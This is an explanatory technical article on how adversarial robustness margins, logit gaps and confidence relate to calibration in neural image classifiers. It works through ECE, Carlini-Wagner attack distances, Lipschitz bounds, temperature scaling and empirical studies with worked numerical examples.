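# Adversarial robustness margins and calibration in neural classifiers

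## Calibration, logits and the meanings of margin

A neural classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes and assigns a probability to each class. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. It is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent probability are right about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. It is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input don't change its answer. Researchers mostly studied calibration and robustness separately until Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported, in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, that easily attacked inputs also tend to get poorly calibrated predictions.

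Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "margin", which some papers use for a distance between two images and others for a difference between two scores. These quantities can behave quite differently.

### From a picture to a confidence

Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and a photograph of a cat. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit: say 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox. Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

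$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, cat, and the confidence is the probability of that class, 0.844. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities or the predicted class, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

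During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For one picture, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss for the cat picture is 0.17. If the same logits had come from a photograph of a dog, the loss would have been 2.17. In expectation, cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the loss itself does not favour miscalibration.

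### Calibration and its usual measure

Most papers start from the definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, a fraction $p$ of its predictions with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

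A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration only makes sense for groups, and two predictions rarely share exactly the same confidence. The usual way out is to put predictions with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is then the average absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

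$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Ten invented predictions are enough to illustrate the calculation. With four bins of equal width, the two bins below 0.5 are empty.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
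|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 (wrong), 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 (wrong), 0.95, 0.95 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.24.

That number doesn't show that the classifier is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other. Dropping the absolute value gives a signed calibration error, here −0.09 + 0.15 = +0.06, which indicates overconfidence on balance. A positive value also means overconfidence in *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), but it means underconfidence in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023). A signed error can be zero even for a badly calibrated model if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. This rarely mattered in the experiments of *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, since most models erred in one direction for nearly all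 their predictions. It is safer to report the two parts separately, here 0.15 for overconfidence and 0.09 for underconfidence. *V-ECE* (2026) proves that, for two-class problems, the underlying calibration error splits exactly into two such parts.

Of ECE's well-known weaknesses, critics most often mention its dependence on the bins. Sorting the same ten predictions into five equal bins instead of four raises the ECE from 0.24 to 0.31. A single bin lowers it to 0.06, because overconfidence and underconfidence then cancel. Ten predictions exaggerate the problem, and how much it matters on real test sets seems to depend on how the confidences are spread. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13 per cent, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences were concentrated on a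 few values such as 90 and 95. But in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which deals with networks that label every pixel of an image, going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed the ECE for most methods and did not change their ranking. Some authors prefer bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, which, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width.

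*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 measures, gives a longer list of problems with ECE. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the most common class, with that class's base rate as its confidence, gets a perfect ECE. ECE usually covers only the top class. It also shrinks as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, so ECEs from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

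ECE's most important weakness for the relation between calibration and margins is that errors within a bin can cancel. A bin might contain 200 predictions, all with confidence 0.80, half for easy images and half for hard ones. If 95 per cent of the easy images and 65 per cent of the hard ones are classified correctly, the bin's accuracy is 0.80 and its ECE is zero, although the classifier is underconfident on the easy images and overconfident on the hard ones. Finer bins would not reveal the error, because the confidences are identical. It appears only when the images are grouped by something other than confidence.

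### The robust margin

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier predict a different class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a large image classifier misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see.

The robust margin of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the predicted class $f(x)$:

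$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

The adversarial robustness margin is a distance in input space. It can be measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the input ($\ell_2$), the largest change to any one pixel value ($\ell_\infty$), or the number of pixels altered ($\ell_0$). Margins in different norms are not comparable. Qin and colleagues, who call the margin "adversarial robustness", use the Euclidean length.

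This definition does not use the true label. If the network classifies a fox as a cat, the robust margin is still positive (barring an exact tie between two classes), because the answer "cat" also survives small changes to the picture. Work on robustness benchmarks often uses a slightly different distance. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest perturbation that makes the answer differ from the true label, which is zero for a picture the network already gets wrong. The two definitions therefore differ only on wrong predictions. This difference matters for calibration because a network is overconfident when it gives more wrong answers than its confidence implies.

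Computing the robust margin exactly is intractable for networks of any practical size, so researchers estimate it by running an attack. Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack picks a target class $t$ other than the current answer and looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Bigr)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If it is too small, the search never reaches the target class, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, using gradient descent in each round. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps when comparing variants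 of the attack. The attack can also start from several random points near the picture to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Repeating it for every possible target and keeping the smallest successful change gives the estimate.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the robust margin. If it finds a successful perturbation of size 0.5, the margin is at most 0.5, but a better attack might find a smaller one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared attack results with the true minimum, which they found with a formal verifier. This was possible because the network, which classified handwritten digits, had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Where the verifier finished, Carlini and Wagner's method came on average within about 12 per cent of the optimum under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum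 was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the perturbation the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When this happened for one target class, it often happened for others on the same digit.

On larger networks, attacks can only be compared with one another. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations, each limited to 2,000 passes through the network, and scored them against the smallest perturbation that any of them had found for each picture. None reached a perfect score. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best $\ell_2$ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 95, close to the leader's 98. On another, which had a certified defence, it scored 60 against the leader's 89. The limit is somewhat unfair to an attack built for many thousands of steps, but the results still suggest that an attack that does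 well on one network may do much worse on another. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each picture, as Scionis and colleagues do, tightens the upper bound on the margin but doesn't make it exact.

How much this matters depends on how the margins are used. If an attack overstated every margin by a tenth, the pictures would stay in the same order, so a study that only ranks them by margin would be unaffected. But the errors on the digit network were uneven, so such a ranking probably puts some pictures in the wrong place.

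### Margins measured in logits

The other quantities that go by the name of margin are differences between logits, so they need no attack to compute, with one exception. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest. It is never negative and it ignores the label. The true-class margin is the logit of the correct class $y$ minus the largest of the others:

$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

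Compare the cat photograph from before with a photograph of a fox that the network gets wrong.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Prediction | Confidence | Logit gap | True-class margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0, 1.0, 0.0 | cat | 0.844 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Fox | 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | cat | 0.547 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 |

The logit gap and the true-class margin are equal when the prediction is correct. When it is wrong, the true-class margin is negative, and it can be well below the negative of the logit gap, as it is here, because the correct class need not be the runner-up. The fox picture thus has a positive robust margin, a positive logit gap and a negative true-class margin, so a claim such as "low-margin inputs are miscalibrated" can mean three different things for this picture, depending on which margin is meant.

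Some authors use all the logit distances, which are the differences between the largest logit and each class's logit. For the cat picture, these are 0, 2 and 3.

The exception is the worst-case true-class margin, which combines both spaces. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, define it as the lowest true-class margin within a given radius $\varepsilon$ of the input:

$$m_\varepsilon(x,y) = \inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} m(x+\delta, y)$$

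The worst-case margin at radius $\varepsilon$ is the smallest logit difference between the correct class and its strongest competitor over all perturbations of an image up to size $\varepsilon$. An attack searches for this minimum but gives only an upper bound on it. If the margin is positive, the network classifies the image correctly and no perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$ changes that. If the network misclassifies the original image, the margin is negative at every radius, because the search includes the unperturbed image.

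### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Two standard remedies for miscalibration come up again and again in this field. Temperature scaling works on a finished network. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

With $T = 2$, the cat picture's logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.0, and its confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, and a temperature below 1 raises it. At very high temperatures, all classes approach equal probability.

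Practitioners fit $T$ by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled data that the network did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem with a single best answer, provided the network makes at least one mistake on the data. If it makes none, which is a real risk with a small calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 1.

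By tuning this single parameter, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. But the same $T$ applies to every input, so in the ten predictions above, a temperature over 1 would improve calibration in the overconfident upper bin and worsen it in the underconfident lower bin.

Label smoothing acts during training instead. The ordinary target for a picture gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. Smoothing moves a share $\varepsilon$ of that probability from the correct class to all $K$ classes equally (this $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the perturbation radius):

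$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With three classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target for the cat picture changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Under the ordinary target, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. Under the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. This happens when the correct logit exceeds both others by ln 28, or about 3.3, and increasing the lead further raises the loss.

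## How robust margin, logit gap and confidence are linked, and where the links break

Two inequalities link the logit gap to confidence and to the robust margin. The first limits the confidence possible at a given gap, and the second sets a lower bound on the robust margin. Neither involves the true label, so they cannot determine how often the network is right, which calibration depends on.

### From the logit gap to confidence

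Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit leaves an expression in logit distances alone:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-d_j}}$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class and $d_j$ is how far the logit of class $j$ lies below the largest. The smallest of these distances is the logit gap $g$. One term of the sum therefore equals $e^{-g}$ and none of the others exceeds it, so with $K$ classes the sum lies between $e^{-g}$ and $(K-1)e^{-g}$. This gives the limits on confidence:

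$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-g}} \;\le\; \hat p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, derive a rearranged form of the same inequality to find which temperatures can give a prediction with a known gap a chosen confidence. Confidence is at the lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place, and approaches the upper limit when all classes but the top two are far behind.

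The earlier cat picture has three classes and a gap of 2, so its confidence must be between 0.787 and 0.881, and it is 0.844. With ten classes and a gap of 3, the range is about 0.69 to 0.95. With a thousand classes, a gap of 3 barely constrains confidence, which could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.95, but a gap of 10 guarantees at least 0.956. The gap determines the confidence exactly only when there are two classes, because the upper and lower limits are then equal.

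With three or more classes, the logit gap and the confidence can rank two inputs in opposite orders. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 have a gap of 2 and give a confidence of 0.787. Logits of 1.8, 0 and −10 have a smaller gap, 1.8, but a higher confidence, 0.858, because the third class gets almost no probability.

### From the logit gap to the robust margin

The second link depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the upper limit on how much the logit vector can change per unit of change in the input. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$ therefore moves the logit vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$.

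To change the answer, the perturbation has to close the gap between the top logit and some rival. The most efficient way is to lower the top logit and raise the rival by the same amount $a$. The gap then shrinks by $2a$, while the logit vector moves by $\sqrt{a^2+a^2} = \sqrt2\,a$. So the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt2$ times the movement of the logits, which is at most $\sqrt2 L\|\delta\|$. No perturbation shorter than $g/(\sqrt2 L)$ can change the answer:

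$$r(x) \;\ge\; \frac{g(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

If the network that classified the cat had $L = 2$, the picture's robust margin would be at least $2/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.71.

The bound comes from Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They state it for the true-class margin, so their version gives a guarantee only for correctly classified inputs. But the proof works for any fixed class, including the predicted one, and *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) states the bound for the two largest outputs, without needing the label. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) extends the bound to other norms. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, for example, both logits can move by the full $L\|\delta\|$, so the $\sqrt2$ becomes a 2. Researchers call the right-hand side the certified radius. The true robust margin lies between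 this lower bound and the upper bound that an attack gives.

A year earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave a sharper, local version of this guarantee in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For each rival class, they divide the difference between the top logit and the rival's by the largest gradient norm of that difference anywhere in a ball around the input. The smallest result over all rivals is a guaranteed margin, as long as it doesn't exceed the ball's radius. The $\sqrt2$ disappears because the gradient is already that of the difference.

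Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain this geometrically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. If the difference between two logits, plotted against the input, has a slope that never exceeds some limit, the curve must stay inside a double cone that opens from the current point. The difference can't reach zero before the cone's lower edge does, at a distance equal to the current difference divided by the slope limit. They also extended the guarantee to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and therefore have kinks where no gradient exists.

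Replacing the largest gradient in the ball with the gradient at the input itself turns the guarantee into a quick estimate:

$$r(x) \;\approx\; \min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier, the estimate is exact because the gradients are the same everywhere. The minimum over rivals matters because the runner-up isn't always the easiest class to reach. Suppose a linear classifier gives a cat picture a cat logit that is 2 above dog and 3 above fox, as before. If the gradient norm is 4 for the cat–dog difference and 10 for the cat–fox difference, dog is 0.5 away but fox is only 0.3 away. The robust margin is then 0.3, the distance to fox, even though fox has only the third-highest logit.

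### How much slack the bound leaves

In an ordinary network, the certified radius can be far smaller than the real margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this slack on a small image classifier and split it into three factors. They used a variant of the bound that treats the last layer separately, and found small successful perturbations with the DeepFool attack.

| Source of slack | Ordinary network | After Lipschitz-margin training |
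|---|---|---|
| Computed limit on $L$ compared with the actual $L$ | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Largest slope anywhere compared with the largest slope near the input | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local bound compared with the perturbation the attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The factors for the ordinary network multiply to about 82. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful perturbation was 0.97. The split into factors is approximate because the actual Lipschitz constants had to be estimated from the steepest gradients found.

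Nearly all the slack comes from computing $L$. The exact constant is intractable for a real network, so the usual method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Lipschitz-margin training adds $\sqrt2 L c$ to the logit of every wrong class during training, where $c$ is the radius the user wants to certify, so the loss is low only if the correct class leads by more than that. With this training, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) likewise argues that controlling $L$ during training, instead of measuring it afterwards, leads the network to learn a function for which the bound is reasonably tight.

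Even an exact global Lipschitz constant could greatly understate the margin. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, and that the transitions alone determine the global constant. In a two-class example with a one-dimensional input, the difference between the logits is 5 everywhere on one side of a strip 0.1 wide and falls from 5 to −5 across the strip, a slope of 100. For an input 3 units from the strip, the true margin is 3.05. The global bound gives 5/100, or 0.05. The quick estimate from the gradient gives infinity, because the gradient at the input is zero. Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee, with a ball that stops at the edge of the strip, gives 3.

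The same example shows that the logit gap does not set an upper limit on the robust margin. If the gap on the flat part were 0.1 instead of 5, the margin would still be just over 3. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that a Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that the two quantities rank inputs in the same order. If the gap can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, one picture may have a margin of 1 and a gap of 0.9 while another has a margin of 2 and a gap of 0.5. Both satisfy the limit, but the picture with the smaller gap is harder to attack.

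Ngnawé and colleagues suggest when ranking inputs by logit gap should give the same order as ranking them by robust margin. The last layer of a network is linear, so dividing the logit difference between two classes by the distance between their weight vectors gives the exact distance to their boundary in feature space, the space of inputs to that layer. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit gap is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. If the earlier layers also preserve distances towards the boundary up to a constant factor, the logit gap is proportional to the robust margin. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, and Ngnawé and colleagues measured rank correlations between logit gap and attack distance from 0.28 to 0.85 across the adversarially trained networks they compared.

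Chaining the two inequalities does give one firm result. A robust margin of $r$ means that the gap is at most $\sqrt2 L r$, and therefore

$$\hat p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sqrt2 L r}}$$

With $L = 1$, an input that an attacker can flip with a perturbation of 0.5 can't have a confidence above 0.67. With $L = 32$, the limit is so close to 1 that it has no practical effect. So in a sufficiently smooth network, easily attacked inputs necessarily get modest confidence, though that confidence may still be too high or too low.

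### Rescaling the logits

Temperature scaling shows how loosely confidence and robust margin are tied together. Dividing all logits by $T$ divides the gap by $T$, but it divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$ as well. Chiron and colleagues write out the consequence for the certified radius:

$$\frac{g/T}{\sqrt2\,(L/T)} = \frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The robust margin is also unchanged, and showing this doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. The logits keep their order at every input, so the network classifies the original picture and every perturbed version of it as before. The decision boundary therefore stays where it was, and the smallest perturbation that stops the network from classifying the picture as a cat is the same size.

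The argument also holds when the temperature varies from input to input, as in the method of Guo, Tao and colleagues, because the order of the logits at each input stays the same. As $T$ goes from very small to very large, the confidence of any one prediction falls from near 1 toward $1/K$ (barring ties). Choosing a temperature for each input of a trained classifier can therefore produce any confidences in that range, well or badly calibrated, without changing any robust margin.

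A temperature inside the training loss, unlike one applied after training, affects which function the network learns. *LipSSD* (2026), which trains object detectors with a controlled Lipschitz constant, multiplies the logits by a number $\tau$ in the classification loss. Larger values of $\tau$ give more accurate but less robust networks. Chiron and colleagues use this difference between rescaling and retraining in their Lipschitz Scaling Training, which adjusts the constraint on $L$ until the fitted temperature is 1.

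### Three test cases

With small artificial classifiers, we can know the margins and the true probabilities exactly. Each of the three cases below has two classes, A and B, so the logit gap determines the confidence.

A probability curve can be steep and still correct. In this example, inputs are numbers spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.04, and the true probability of class A at $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-100x})$. A network with logits $50x$ and $-50x$ reproduces this probability exactly.

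| Input | Logit gap | Confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.03 |

Every input is within 0.04 of the decision boundary, and the network is perfectly calibrated. Because the network is linear, the certified radius equals the true margin, so the small margins are not due to a loose bound.

Whether 0.04 is small depends on the units of the input. Stretching the input axis by a factor of 100, and adjusting the network to match, makes every margin 100 times larger but leaves every confidence and label unchanged. Calibration doesn't change either, because it depends only on how confidence and correctness occur together, not on distances between inputs such as the robust margin.

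Forcing this network to be smoother would worsen its calibration without making it more robust. Chiron and colleagues argue that a low Lipschitz constant makes underconfidence unavoidable where the true probabilities change sharply. If the slope of the logit difference could not exceed 10, the gap at 0.03 would be at most 0.3 and the confidence at most 0.574, for predictions that are right 95.3 per cent of the time. If the boundary stayed at zero, the robust margin would still be 0.03.

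**Well-separated clusters with noisy labels.** Inputs now form two clusters, one between −6 and −4 and the other between 4 and 6. The left cluster is class B and the right cluster is class A, except that a random 20 per cent of the labels are flipped. The network predicts the cluster's class with 99 per cent confidence for every input. It might have been trained on clean labels and then used on data with noisy ones.

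The boundary is at zero, so every robust margin is at least 4. According to *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), when classes lie at least a distance $c$ apart, a classifier can be guaranteed robust up to $c/2$. The clusters are 8 apart, so a margin of 4 is as good as the geometry allows for the points nearest the boundary. The function isn't steep either, because the logit gap in the clusters is ln 99, about 4.6, and the logit difference has to change by only 9.2 over a distance of 8. Yet the network is 99 per cent confident and right only 80 per cent of the time, so its ECE is 0.19, all of it overconfidence.

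A temperature of about 3.3 reduces the logit gap to ln 4 and the confidence to 0.80, which eliminates the calibration error. The margins are still at least 4.

**Networks with equal logit gaps can have different gradients.** Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the second is zero throughout the data. Network 1 has a logit difference of $2x_1$, and network 2 has one of $2x_1 + 10x_2$. Both networks have the same logit difference on every data point, so their predictions, confidences and accuracy are also the same, and no calibration measure computed on such data could distinguish them.

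At the input $(1, 0)$, both networks have a logit gap of 2 and a confidence of 0.881. The gradient of the logit difference has length 2 in network 1 and $\sqrt{104}$, about 10.2, in network 2. Dividing the gap by these lengths gives robust margins of 1.0 and 0.196. The shortest successful attack on network 2 changes the first coordinate by only 0.04 and the second by 0.19. The second coordinate is zero throughout the data, so its weight never affects a prediction there, and calibration on the data does not constrain it.

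### A bound that uses the labels

The result that comes closest to linking margins with calibration by mathematics alone is a theorem from Morosini and colleagues, which uses the worst-case true-class margin $m_\varepsilon$:

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m_\varepsilon(x,y)}\bigr]$$

The proof starts with a single prediction, where the difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is at most one minus the probability of the correct class. By the same reasoning as for confidence above, that quantity is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the true-class margin. The worst-case margin is never larger than the ordinary one, so substituting it never lowers the bound. Averaging the bound over all inputs then gives an upper bound on the ECE.

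Large worst-case margins on every input would therefore guarantee good calibration. But each wrong prediction contributes a term greater than 1 to the average, so a ten-class network with 5 per cent errors gets a bound above 0.45, however well calibrated it is. For the noisy clusters the bound is at least 19.8, although an ECE cannot exceed 1. Morosini and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, and a large value is compatible with perfect calibration.

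On data that the network classifies without error, a lower bound on the ECE also holds, so the ordinary true-class margins determine the ECE up to constant factors. This case is special because accuracy is 1, so the ECE is just the average amount by which confidence falls short of 1. Temperature scaling changes the margins in the theorem, and therefore the bound, but not distances in input space.

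The first two test cases can occur in one network. Suppose its logit gap rises from zero at the boundary with a slope of 100 until it reaches 4.6, then stays there, and that half the inputs come from the narrow band around zero and half from the two noisy clusters. This network is perfectly calibrated on the inputs that are easy to attack and overconfident by 19 percentage points on those that are hard to attack, which is the reverse of the pattern that Qin and colleagues reported. Because the definitions allow this, any consistent relation between robust margin and calibration in trained networks would be an empirical fact about their data and training that needs an explanation.

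## Evidence that easily attacked inputs are miscalibrated

Qin and colleagues looked for a relation between adversarial robustness and calibration in three image classifiers. A picture with a small robust margin lies close to the decision boundary, so a network should be unsure about it. Because neural networks are often overconfident, Qin and colleagues predicted that the classifiers would be poorly calibrated on easily attacked pictures.

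### Ten groups of pictures, ranked by attack distance

All three networks were convolutional, meaning their layers compute features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Qin and colleagues trained them without adversarial examples or label smoothing. The largest of the three datasets, ImageNet, contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Test pictures | Pictures per group |
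|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-29 | 91.4% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 79.2% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 25,000 | 2,500 |

They ran Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack on every test image and recorded the length of the perturbation that changed the network's answer. The attack succeeded on all of them. They then sorted the images by this length, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared mean confidence, accuracy and ECE on the unperturbed images in each group.

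The attack was fairly short, with three rounds of binary search and at most 500 steps in each, so it probably overstated the true margins by more than a longer attack would have. If the overstatement varied randomly from picture to picture, it would move some pictures into neighbouring groups, which would tend to blur a difference between groups rather than create one. The choice of norm is harder to dismiss, because another norm could rank the pictures differently.

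On all three datasets, accuracy and confidence both rose with the margin, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest at small margins, and the ECE was close to zero at large margins. The exception was ImageNet's least robust group, which was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

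The CIFAR-100 network had an ECE of 6.1 per cent on the whole test set, so confidence can't have exceeded accuracy by more than 6.1 percentage points on average over the ten groups. If the excess was close to zero in the five most robust groups, it averaged at most about 12 percentage points in the other five.

Predictions for easily attacked pictures also varied more between training runs. Qin and colleagues trained each network several times from different random starting weights, took the variance of each picture's predicted probability across the runs, and averaged it over the pictures in a group. This variance was much higher for pictures with small margins on all three datasets. Some of this difference is expected, because a probability close to 1 in every run has little room to vary.

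### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

Confidence can't exceed 1, so a group's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. If the network gets 99 per cent of a group right, it can be overconfident by at most 1 percentage point, compared with 40 points if it gets 60 per cent right. Accuracy rose with the margin, so the most robust groups had little room for overconfidence, which makes the near-zero ECE at large margins weaker evidence than it seems.

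On ImageNet, the exception, the least robust group had the lowest accuracy, and so the most room for overconfidence, but it was still fairly well calibrated. This suggests that room for overconfidence doesn't fully explain why easily attacked inputs are miscalibrated.

ECE is also biased in favour of the robust groups. Suppose 1,000 predictions are perfectly calibrated and their confidences are spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1. Each bin holds 200 predictions, and chance fluctuations in their accuracy alone produce an ECE of about 2 percentage points. If all 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.999 instead, chance produces less than 0.1 points. A perfectly calibrated network would therefore tend to have a higher measured ECE at small margins, where confidences are lower and more spread out. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in the plain difference between mean confidence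 and accuracy, which doesn't have this bias, so chance can't explain the pattern.

A more serious limitation is that all three networks were overconfident overall. Temperature scaling changes every confidence but no margin, as Chiron and colleagues point out for the certified radius, so each picture would stay in its group. But once scaling has lowered mean confidence to match accuracy, any overconfident groups must be offset by underconfident ones. Confidence also can't exceed accuracy in every group if a network is underconfident overall from the start. Chiron and colleagues trained one such network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its best temperature of about 0.54 shows that its confidences were too low. Qin and colleagues' finding can't hold in its reported form for a network like that, and miscalibration might be worst at quite different margins.

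The amount of overconfidence also depends on how a network was trained, even when accuracy is nearly the same. Qin and colleagues' Wide ResNet (the WRN-28-10 in the table) had 79.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an ECE of 6.1 per cent. Guo, Tao and colleagues report a Wide ResNet with 79.3 per cent accuracy on the same dataset and an ECE of 15.3 per cent. The excess confidence in each margin group would presumably differ between the two networks as well.

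Finally, the easily attacked pictures had lower confidence as well as smaller margins. Perhaps these networks are overconfident whenever their confidence is around 0.7, whether or not the picture is easy to attack. In that case the margin would add no information beyond the confidence. Testing this requires comparing pictures with the same confidence but different margins, which the ten groups don't allow.

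### Equal confidence, different logit gaps

Guo, Tao and colleagues come closer to this comparison, but they use the logit gap instead of the robust margin. They sorted ImageNet pictures into groups by the logit gap of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and plotted its accuracy against its confidence separately for each group.

With 1,000 classes, two predictions can have the same confidence but very different logit gaps. At a confidence of 0.6, if one other class gets 0.38, the gap is ln(0.6/0.38), or about 0.46. If the remaining 0.4 is instead spread evenly over the other 999 classes, each gets about 0.0004 and the gap is about 7.3. A perfectly calibrated network could still be right more often in one case than in the other, as long as the two averaged 60 per cent.

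In the transformer, predictions with larger gaps tended to be right more often than predictions with similar confidence and smaller gaps. The small-gap group was well calibrated and the large-gap group was underconfident. This is nearly the reverse of what Qin and colleagues found, since the miscalibration was in the predictions that looked safest. (Guo, Tao and colleagues describe the network's overall calibration as near-perfect, but they also list its ECE as 5.62 per cent, which is higher than the 3.65 per cent of their convolutional ResNet-50.)

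The limit on overconfidence helps explain the difference. A network can hardly be overconfident on a group of pictures it classifies with very high accuracy, but it can be underconfident on them by a wide margin. So if its confidences are generally too low, the error can easily appear among the easy pictures.

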